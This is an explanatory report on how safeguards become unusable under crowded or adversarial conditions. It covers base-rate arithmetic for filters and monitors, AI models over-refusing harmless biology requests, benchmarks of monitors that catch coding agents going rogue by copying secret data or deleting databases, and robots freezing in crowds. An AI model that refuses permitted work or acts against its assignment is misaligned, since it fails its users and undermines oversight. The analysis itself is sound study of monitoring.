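# When safety mechanisms make a system unusable: false alarms, refusals and shutdowns under crowded or adversarial conditions

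## What it means for a safeguard to make a system useless

A safeguard is any mechanism that blocks, flags or stops a system's behaviour to prevent harm. It can be so strict that some people can no longer use the system. For example, in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter that left more than 95% of sessions untouched. But the filter diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so a biologist in effect got the weaker model.

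The problem is older than AI. Hospital alarms, network intrusion detectors and emergency stops on machines can all work well under ordinary conditions but bring work to a halt when conditions are bad. There is still little evidence about the problem in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts, lists the trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's usefulness among the challenges for policymakers. It also notes that little is known about how safeguards perform across the many real uses of AI.

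### Filters, monitors and shutdown triggers

A filter acts on each input separately, as when an email filter sends one message to the inbox and the next to the junk folder. In a chatbot, the filter is usually a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Some filters offer a fallback, a reduced service such as an answer from a less capable model.

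A monitor raises an alarm and leaves the judgement to something else, normally a person. Examples include bedside equipment that alerts a nurse and software that flags a suspicious account for a company's security team.

A shutdown trigger, such as a pressure sensor that closes down a chemical plant, stops the whole system. If it does this when there is no real danger, engineers call the false shutdown a spurious trip.

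Real systems combine these kinds of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI companies logging information, filtering or modifying content, flagging abnormal activity, shutting systems down and triggering failsafes, often on the same product. The distinction still matters because a mistake has different consequences in each case. When a filter wrongly blocks an answer, one user loses that answer. A false alarm from a monitor takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, leaving less for the next alarm. A false shutdown makes the system unavailable to all its users.

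### Four possible outcomes

Any safeguard that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are actually harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 (correct alarms) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 900 |
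| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is also called a false positive, and a miss is also called a false negative. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are truly harmful, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the safeguard blocks or flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. People easily confuse the two because both depend on the same 45 false alarms. An honest user cares about the false-positive rate because it is the chance that the filter will block a harmless request, while a reviewer who works through the alarms cares about precision because it determines how much of their time goes to false ones.

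Published figures often match neither definition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% of production traffic. That is a share of all requests, including harmful ones, and the corresponding figure in the table would be 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 counts sessions, so a session with one diverted request out of fifty counts the same as one in which the filter diverted every request. Both numbers are also averages over all users, which is their main weakness as a guide to usefulness.

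### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the safeguard acts when the score is above a threshold its designers chose. Harmful inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap, so at any threshold the safeguard will miss some harmful inputs, act on some harmless ones, or both.

Here is the same invented filter with the threshold in four places. The row for 0.5 repeats the counts above.

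| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 9 | 1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 5% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 225 | 25% | 30% |
| 0 (blocks everything) | 0 | 900 | 100% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but causes more false alarms, and the number of false alarms per additional harmful request stopped rises steeply. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests and adds 36 false alarms, fewer than two per request stopped. From 0.5 to 0.3, the ratio is 12 to one. For the last five harmful requests it is 135 to one, because by then the filter is flagging the large number of requests that nobody had reason to suspect.

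Moving a detector's threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and misses. Reducing both requires a better detector, whose scores for harmless and harmful requests overlap less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports such an improvement. The new filter refused 0.050% of production traffic, down from 0.073% for the previous generation, and testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at about a quarter of the earlier rate. Anthropic says an earlier version had increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%.

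The new system works in two stages. A linear probe, a statistical test that needs very little computing, checks every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score is above the probe's threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier rather than blocking it, so a false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing time and the user may never notice. The discovery rate depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried, so it is less firm than the refusal rate.

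Combining filters can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Take two filters like the one in the first table, each with a false-positive rate of 5% and each missing 20% of harmful requests, and assume that their errors are independent. If either filter can block a request, misses drop to 4% but the false-positive rate rises to 9.75%. If both must agree, false positives drop to 0.25% but misses rise to 36%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests "defence-in-depth", such as a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors. Where each layer can refuse a request by itself, the false alarms of all the layers add up, as in the first case. The independence assumption is also generous, since an input that confuses one filter will often confuse the other.

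### Borderline inputs

A borderline input is harmless, but a safeguard can't easily tell it from a harmful one with the information it has. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal (when an AI model refuses requests it should have answered), gives the example "How to kill a python process", which means how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. The paper describes how training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more borderline ones.

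That question is borderline only for a detector that relies on the words "kill" and "python". Any programmer can see that it is innocent, and a better detector can classify it correctly. Other inputs stay borderline however good the detector is. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that step could look much the same from a pharmacologist as from a poisoner. The requests differ in who is asking and why, and a filter that receives only the text lacks that information.

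Some harmful inputs are as hard to classify as borderline harmless ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined an intervention that made three language models refuse more often, and measured how far each prompt's score lay from the classifier's boundary. On average, harmful prompts that the models still answered lay closer to the boundary than those they had begun to refuse, and harmless prompts that they newly refused lay closer than those they still answered. So misses and false alarms both come in good part from the same narrow band of scores near the boundary.

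Designers sometimes add a safety margin, which means the safeguard also blocks some inputs that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. How much this obstructs legitimate use depends on how many people need those inputs for ordinary purposes.

### Where density comes from

Density is the number of borderline inputs or simultaneous hazards a safeguard encounters per unit of traffic, time or space. It can rise for different reasons, without any change to the safeguard.

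A safeguard can block few requests overall and still make a system useless to some users, because requests that are hard to judge are more common in some kinds of work. Imagine a filter that blocks 60% of borderline requests and no others. Among general users, 1% of requests are borderline, so the filter blocks 0.6% of what they ask. In one profession, 90% of requests are borderline, so it blocks 54%. If that profession sends 5% of the traffic, the overall rate is about 3.3%, which seems tolerable but is far from what either group experiences. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test, found a similar pattern. The filter blocked all 15 harmless exam questions in high-school biology and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test used few questions and was run at a single point in time, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't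 give a reliable rate.

A safeguard also triggers more often when many hazards are present at once. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a robot for any one hazard. With 20 independent hazards, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the error rate per hazard is the same.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of that day, its robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a concentrated spike, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. The company had introduced the check out of caution when its fleet was smaller,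 and says it had worked well in smaller outages. This is the company's own account, and Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. The account also omits how many requests there were and how long the cars waited, so we can't calculate from it the density at which the check broke down. Still, it is clear enough that the backlog formed because requests that were manageable one at a time all drew on the same capacity to answer them.

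The remaining source is an opponent who chooses the inputs. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) divides attacks on security classifiers by the error that the attacker wants. A virus writer wants a miss, while an unscrupulous merchant, in the paper's example, may want a false alarm, so that a security system mistakes a competitor's customers for intruders and turns them away. The second kind of attacker does not need to get past the safeguard, because the harm comes from the safeguard blocking legitimate users.

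Attackers can also make a detector's measured error rates unreliable. Many learning methods assume that the inputs a detector receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno and colleagues point out that attackers who control some of the inputs can easily break this assumption. A false-positive rate of 5% measured on last month's traffic may not hold this month, because someone who has found out which harmless inputs set off the alarm can send only those.

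### Failing to protect, and protecting by preventing use

Barreno and colleagues give a security classifier two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from whatever the system protects, and missed attacks violate it. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, and false alarms tend to violate it because the classifier itself turns away legitimate inputs.

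A safeguard can fail by letting harmful inputs through or by blocking legitimate use. The filter with its threshold at 0 blocks everything, so it stops every harmful input but makes the system unusable. It would still get a perfect score on a test that used only harmful inputs. People notice at once when a system refuses them, but a harmful input that gets through may go unnoticed until it does damage, or may never be noticed. Barreno and colleagues observe that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, and that the risks can be even greater when they do not detect it.

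How useless a safeguard makes a system depends on what else people can use. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite a widely used RNA-analysis program in another programming language. The filter immediately flagged the request and offered a weaker model, which Patro had already been using for similar jobs, so the fallback added nothing. Anthropic makes a different comparison, arguing that without a very broad biology filter it would have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with no release, biologists lost nothing and everyone else gained a better model, but biologists lost a great deal compared with having the same model with a more precise filter. Both comparisons are fair, and disputes over whether a safeguard is "too strict" are often about which one to use.

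The question is at what density a safeguard stops being worth having in its present form, and what follows when it does. The safeguard can usually be changed instead of removed. After the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo began refining its confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet and giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

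## Why most alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate

The invented filter in the first table had a precision of 64% when one request in ten was harmful. Suppose it moves, with the same threshold, to a service where only one request in 1,000 is harmful. It still catches 80% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. But out of 100,000 requests, it now raises 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Its precision falls to 1.6% only because harmful requests are rarer.

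### Bayes' rule for alarms

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the false-positive rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, which is the share of harmful inputs that the safeguard catches. (Many papers call the detection rate "recall".) Out of *N* inputs, *bN* are harmful, and the safeguard flags a share *d* of them, which gives *dbN* correct alarms. The other (1 − *b*)*N* inputs are harmless, and the safeguard flags a share *f* of them, which gives *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

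precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the theorem that connects the probability of an alarm given harm (*d*) with the probability of harm given an alarm (precision). The ratio of correct to false alarms is even simpler:

correct alarms / false alarms = (*d* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

Here *d*/*f* describes the detector and *b*/(1 − *b*) describes the traffic. For the filter above, *d*/*f* is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. With one harmful request for every nine harmless ones, the filter raises 16 correct alarms for every 9 false ones. With one for every 999, it raises 16 correct alarms for every 999 false ones. Since *d* can't be more than 1, most alarms will be false whenever the false-positive rate is higher than roughly the base rate. A detector for something that happens once in 10,000 inputs therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 or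 lower for at least half its alarms to be correct.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging such a result by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the disease is.

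### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson applied this to software that watches a computer network for intruders. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It might produce a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) every day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 intrusion records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

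Suppose a detector checks about a million records, 20 of which come from intrusions. If it catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, it raises about 10 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it instead wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, which is still a low error rate, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

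Counting single records exaggerates the security officer's workload, because one intrusion sets off several alarms. Axelsson therefore also grouped a day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of these events were intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would give the officer one false alarm a day, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 100. At the higher rate, one person might get through all 102 alarms in a day, but only two would be real.

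A better detection rate hardly improves precision. At the lower false-positive rate, precision is 66% if the detector catches every intrusion record and 58% if it misses 30% of them. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concluded that designers must leave out any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity. Making a rule more general, so that it catches more variants of an attack, raises that chance.

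When Axelsson's detector raises no alarm about a record, the record is almost certainly harmless. That is little evidence that the detector works, because the same would be true of a detector that never raised one, which would be right about 99.998% of records. Overall accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, is therefore nearly useless as a measure when harm is rare.

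Axelsson assumed his traffic figures, except for the ten records per intrusion, which he estimated from a study of traces in real logs. His conclusion doesn't depend much on these figures. He pointed out that the problem would persist until intrusions made up roughly 30% of activity, and a site with that many intrusions would have more serious problems than false alarms.

### The same calculation for AI agents

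An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending emails. Developers can attach a monitor that watches for actions outside the agent's assignment. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 9,429 runs by coding agents, some of which go rogue partway through, for instance by copying out secret data or deleting a database. Their best monitor, a language model that judged each step, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones.

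In their larger test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue. At that base rate:

precision = (0.954 × 0.081) / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 60%

Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% realistic and chose it to be lower than the failure rates in several other benchmarks. But many of those benchmarks were designed to provoke failures, and *StepShield* says it generated artificial rogue events partly because genuine ones are rare. Suppose 0.1% of runs are rogue. Out of 100,000 runs, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 rogue ones and wrongly flag about 5,600 others, so its precision would be 1.7%. To get back to 60%, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06%, nearly 90 times lower than its current rate.

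The 5.6% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, which puts precision between 42% and 76% at the 8.1% base rate. The uncertainty matters much less at a 0.1% base rate, where precision is below 4% even with the lowest false alarm rate in the interval.

*StepShield* also tested a worse monitor, a set of 847 pattern-matching rules that caught 86.1% of rogue runs but flagged 77.8% of clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision is 8.9%, so an alarm barely raises the probability that a run is rogue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors of failed runs rather than rogue ones. Their precision was 97% to 99% on test data in which 144 of 165 runs were failures. The paper calculates that one of these detectors would have a precision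 of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they tested themselves, a simple statistical model, ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time. If only 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

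The table applies the formula to the published detection and false-positive rates. The base rates are for comparison, and nobody has measured the true ones.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (Felicia and colleagues) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 65% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Failure detector (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*) | 63.2% | 10% | 41% | 6% | 0.6% |
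| Statistical model (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77.1% | 19.2% | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Pattern-matching rules (Felicia and colleagues) | 86.1% | 77.8% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, applies a simple correction for misleading test results. It recalculates each monitor's precision using a base rate chosen to match the setting where people will use the monitor. This assumes that the false-positive rate will be the same there as in the test, which is often untrue.

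### More attacks, or more borderline inputs

A sudden rise in alarms can come from more attacks or from more harmless inputs that look like attacks. Precision rises in the first case and falls in the second.

Imagine a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests. It blocks 0.2% of ordinary harmless requests and 30% of borderline ones. When 1% of harmless traffic is borderline, the filter blocks

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.5%

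of it. When 60% is borderline, it blocks

0.40 × 0.2% + 0.60 × 30% ≈ 18%.

Here is what happens with 100,000 requests:

| Traffic | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests, 1% of the rest borderline | 90 | 498 | 588 | 15% |
| 1,000 harmful requests, 1% of the rest borderline | 900 | 493 | 1,393 | 65% |
| 100 harmful requests, 60% of the rest borderline | 90 | 18,062 | 18,152 | 0.5% |

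A tenfold increase in attacks more than doubles the number of alarms, and most of them are now correct. If borderline requests increase instead, alarms rise thirtyfold and almost all of them are false. An operator who sees only the number of alarms can't tell which has happened without investigating a sample. If they mistake an increase in borderline requests for an increase in attacks, they may lower the threshold, and the filter will then block even more borderline requests.

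Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect while holding the share of attacks at 2%. Their statistical model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of borderline ones ("hard negatives"). Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard negatives, and 3.9% when all of them were. Replacing all the ordinary runs with hard negatives lowered precision as much as cutting the share of attacks from 2% to about 0.6%. The runs were synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to real agents, but the two other simple detectors trained on tool use and behaviour also flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary runs.

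A single false-positive rate is therefore of little use without a description of the harmless inputs it was measured on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares a linear probe with separate classifiers after setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, addresses this by measuring false positives separately on random traffic and on harmless prompts that tend to trigger the detector.

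Harmless inputs can also cause false alarms because they are new. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the tools that agents were using, so that every tool appeared as one absent from the detectors' training data. The false-positive rate of one detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tools, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that rate, if 2% of inputs were attacks, fewer than 3% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. Training the network with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, so designers who expect this failure can prevent it. A company that gives its agents new tools could otherwise see a sudden rise in false alarms.

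### How errors build up over a long task

So far each run or request has counted once. Many monitors check every action an agent takes, and a long task gives them many chances to be wrong. The sum is the same as for the robot that faced 20 hazards at once. If a monitor wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless actions is

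1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, measured on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% over 50 checked actions, 55% over 200 and 87% over 500. If each false alarm ended the task, an agent would fail more than half the time on any harmless task longer than about 170 checked actions.

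A monitor's errors cluster, so treating them as independent is a convenient simplification. An agent clearing out old test databases will issue many similar delete commands, and a monitor that misjudges the first will probably misjudge the next. The actions in one task also share a user, a project and a set of instructions, so whatever confuses the monitor at the start is usually still there later. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) studies software that scores each step of an agent's work. It makes the same point about those scores, which depend on one another in complicated ways and can't safely be treated as independent.

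Clustering concentrates false alarms in a few tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and each task has 200 actions, the average is 0.8 false alarms per task. If the errors are independent, a little over half of all tasks have at least one. If they all fall in one task in ten, where the monitor wrongly flags 4% of actions, the average is the same, but 90% of tasks have no false alarms and the rest have about eight each. Most users would then say that the monitor works perfectly, while a few would find the agent unusable.

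There is little public data on whether false alarms occur independently or cluster in certain sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a blocked action. Independent errors on 0.4% of checked actions would produce that figure if sessions had about 26 checked actions each, and longer sessions would point to clustering. The announcement doesn't give session lengths, and some of the blocks were presumably correct, so the figure is consistent with either possibility.

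A way around the problem is to stop counting actions and count whole tasks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define false-alarm risk for a sequence, which can be a text, a chain of reasoning or a conversation. If *s*ₜ is a safety score at step *t*, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score drops below the threshold λ, the risk is

*R*(λ) = P(*s*ₜ < λ at some step *t*, given that the whole sequence is safe).

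It is the chance that a harmless sequence sets off at least one alarm, so a task with eight false alarms counts the same as a task with one. The definition does not assume that alarms are independent.

It also leads to a simple way of choosing the threshold. The designer collects sequences known to be safe and records the lowest score in each, because that score determines whether the monitor would have sounded at any point in the sequence. The designer then sets the threshold so that only a small share of these lowest scores fall below it, with a slight correction for sample size. With 199 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, for example, at most nine of the lowest scores may fall below the threshold. Clustering needs no separate correction, because the calculation treats each sequence as a whole.

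An older method divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which is about detecting when an image generator is in the process of reproducing a training picture, includes it as one of three valid options. For a limit of 5% over 200 steps, each step may have a false-positive rate of only 0.025%. This keeps the total risk within the limit but is often stricter than necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which no two false positives occur in the same sequence.

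Ignoring the length of the sequence can produce far more false alarms than intended. In one experiment, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a monitor to wrongly flag at most 40% of successful runs as failing. A simple rule, which stopped a run if its estimated chance of success ever fell below 40%, flagged 60% of the successful runs. Their own method, which sets its threshold using whole runs, flagged 31%. Keeping to the limit meant catching slightly fewer of the failing runs, 78% compared with 84% for the simple rule.

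These guarantees hold only if the sequences used to set the threshold resemble those the monitor is later used on, so a shift towards borderline tasks can break them. They limit the false-positive rate but not precision, which also depends on the base rate of bad tasks. A monitor that flags 5% of safe tasks and catches every bad one has a precision of only 2% when one task in 1,000 is bad.

### When checking an alarm is cheap

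A low precision may not matter if a person or a program can check alarms cheaply. At a precision of 2%, finding each real problem takes 50 checks on average. If each check costs one cent, that is 50 cents to find a problem that would cost thousands of dollars if missed. More generally, checking an alarm is worthwhile when the precision multiplied by the loss prevented by catching a real problem exceeds the cost of the check.

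Engineers can reduce false alarms by checking flagged cases a second time. Anthropic's coding agent does this with a two-stage check, much like the company's chatbot filters. The quick first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions lowers that rate to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

This works only if the first stage passes its alarms on, though. *StepShield* tested a combination in which the pattern-matching rules decided the high-confidence cases and sent only the uncertain ones to the language-model judge. The combination flagged 44.4% of clean runs, compared with 5.6% for the judge alone, and caught fewer rogue runs. The rules were often wrong even when their confidence was high, and the judge did not review those cases.

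The check also needs information that the original detector didn't use, or used badly. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from agent monitors in four test settings. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each setting came from safe runs. When they sorted the alarms by the monitor's own score, false and correct ones were mixed throughout the list, so no cut-off could separate them. They trained a separate model to put the likely false alarms first, which helps reviewers choose where to start, but someone still has to look into each alarm before dismissing it.

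Interruptions also take time, even if the check itself is quick. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors for robots controlled by AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It calculated the false-alarm rate above which a monitor wastes more time than it saves, based on how often the robots failed, how long their attempts lasted and when the alarms came. For one monitor, this break-even rate was 1.01% with one robot model and 0.45% with another. The actual rates were 7.25% and 7.04%, so the monitor wasted more time than it saved with both models, even though it caught 88% of failures with the first and 52% with the second. These figures are for simulated household-style tasks where a failure wastes time. If a failure could injure somebody, the break-even rate would be much higher.

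At a base rate of 0.1%, the *StepShield* judge raises about 59 false alarms for each rogue run it catches. If a human reviewer takes five minutes to dismiss each one, that is nearly five hours of work per catch. Five hours is little time to spend saving a company's main database, but a lot to spend stopping an agent from editing the wrong file. This estimate also assumes that the reviewer checks the last alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this even for his small network, where one person would have had time to investigate every alarm. He expected that a security officer who kept finding nothing would start ignoring the alarms altogether.

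## The robot that freezes in a crowd

Axelsson's detector evaluated each record separately, but a robot moving among people has to pass many safety checks at once. Each check can be sensible on its own, yet together they can rule out every action. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the best-known case, which they called the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner (the software that chooses its path) rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. A usable path normally exists, so the stop is a false shutdown.

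### How the planner runs out of paths

A conventional planner tracks the people nearby and predicts each person's movements separately, as if nobody reacted to anyone else or to the robot. The simplest method assumes that people keep walking at their current velocity. Since they also turn, slow down and speed up, the planner surrounds each predicted position with a zone where the person might be. The zone grows with every step into the future because there are no new measurements to correct the prediction. The planner then looks for a path that avoids all the zones. The zones leave wide gaps when few people are around, but in a dense crowd they merge and cover the floor between the robot and its goal.

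A toy calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a robot can choose among ten paths, each pedestrian leaves any given path clear with probability 0.9, and all of these events are independent. With *n* pedestrians, a path is clear with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that all ten are blocked is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ)¹⁰.

| Pedestrians | Chance that a given path is clear | Chance that the robot is stuck |
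|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 12% | 27% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 86% |

With eight times as many pedestrians, the robot gets stuck about 6,500 times as often. If it had only one path to choose from, it would get stuck 41% of the time with five pedestrians, and anyone testing it would notice. The nine alternative paths make this rare in light crowds, so testers could miss the problem there. Real paths aren't independent, because one group in a doorway can block them all, so a real robot may get stuck with fewer people around.

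Each pedestrian adds one reasonable rule, to stay out of that person's way. The robot could obey any single rule. Engineers call a set of rules jointly infeasible when no action satisfies all of them, and checking the rules one at a time will not reveal this conflict.

### Why better prediction does not cure it

Predicting each person more accurately shrinks the zones, but the robot still freezes in larger crowds. In the toy calculation, suppose better prediction halves the chance that a pedestrian blocks a path, from 10% to 5%. The robot is then stuck 25% of the time with 40 pedestrians and 85% of the time with 80, which is about as often as it was stuck with 40 before the improvement.

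*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) considers the limiting case, in which the planner is given everyone's exact future path. The planner scores each possible route for the robot by its length plus penalties for collisions, where lower is better. Because the floor area is fixed and every extra person takes up some of it, even the best route's score gets worse as the crowd grows. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder, for example, the planner finds no gap and sends the robot all the way round them, even if they would have moved apart to let it through.

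"Perfect" prediction here means knowing where people would go if the robot had no effect on them. But people adjust their paths to one another, which is how they get through crowds that would freeze the planner, and they also adjust to a robot if they notice it.

Trautman and Krause therefore predicted everyone's movements together, with the robot as one more member of the crowd. Their model starts with the separate predictions and multiplies them by a factor for each pair at each moment,

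1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the size of the safety margin and α sets its strength. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two people are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are a distance *h* apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance. Futures in which people collide become very improbable, and the likely ones that remain are those in which people and robot bend their paths around each other. The robot finds the most probable combined future, takes its own next step in it, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

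### The cafeteria experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, among unscripted customers. The team completed 488 of roughly 800 attempted runs over about three months. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was acting to avoid a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

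A non-cooperative planner, which predicted each person separately, was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The full cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, and a cooperative planner with a cruder model of where each person was heading was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. The cruder planner was safer than the non-cooperative one even though it predicted individuals less accurately, which supports the claim that cooperation matters more than predicting individuals accurately.

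The paper's main result is that the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the full cooperative planner. This overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the non-cooperative planner faced denser crowds. It had 58 of its 126 runs in the four densest bands for which the paper gives counts, compared with 21 of 108 for the cooperative planner. If the full cooperative planner had faced the same mix of densities, with its own failure rate in each band, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, and its simpler version in about 42%. Cooperation still helps, but it at most halves the failures, and the estimates for the densest crowds are based on only a few runs.

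The non-cooperative planner was so cautious that it found no safe way through the middle. Rather than stand still, it usually tried to creep along the walls, which was dangerous because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that without hitting something.

The team also tested a reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that seemed safe and stopped when no speed did. It was always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the lunchtime crowd to clear. Such methods are still useful in lighter traffic. *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple reactive scheme for groups of robots performs well up to moderate densities, with far less computing than a central planner.

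At most densities, up to nearly 1 person per square metre, the full cooperative planner was only a little slower than human operators steering the robot remotely. But the humans did better at every density, and all the planners consistently failed above 0.8. Trautman and colleagues normalised their densities so that 1 stands for a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, which makes the figures hard to compare with those from other experiments.

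### When safety rules contradict each other

Joint infeasibility also affects safety filters that come with mathematical guarantees. Many of them use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much room a system has left before it can no longer avoid danger. Suppose a robot is at distance *d* from a person, must stay at least *D* away, and can brake at rate *A*. It can stop in time as long as it approaches no faster than

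√(2*A*(*d* − *D*)).

If the robot has two metres to spare and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, its speed limit is 2 metres per second. The filter changes the robot's commands only as much as needed to keep it within that limit.

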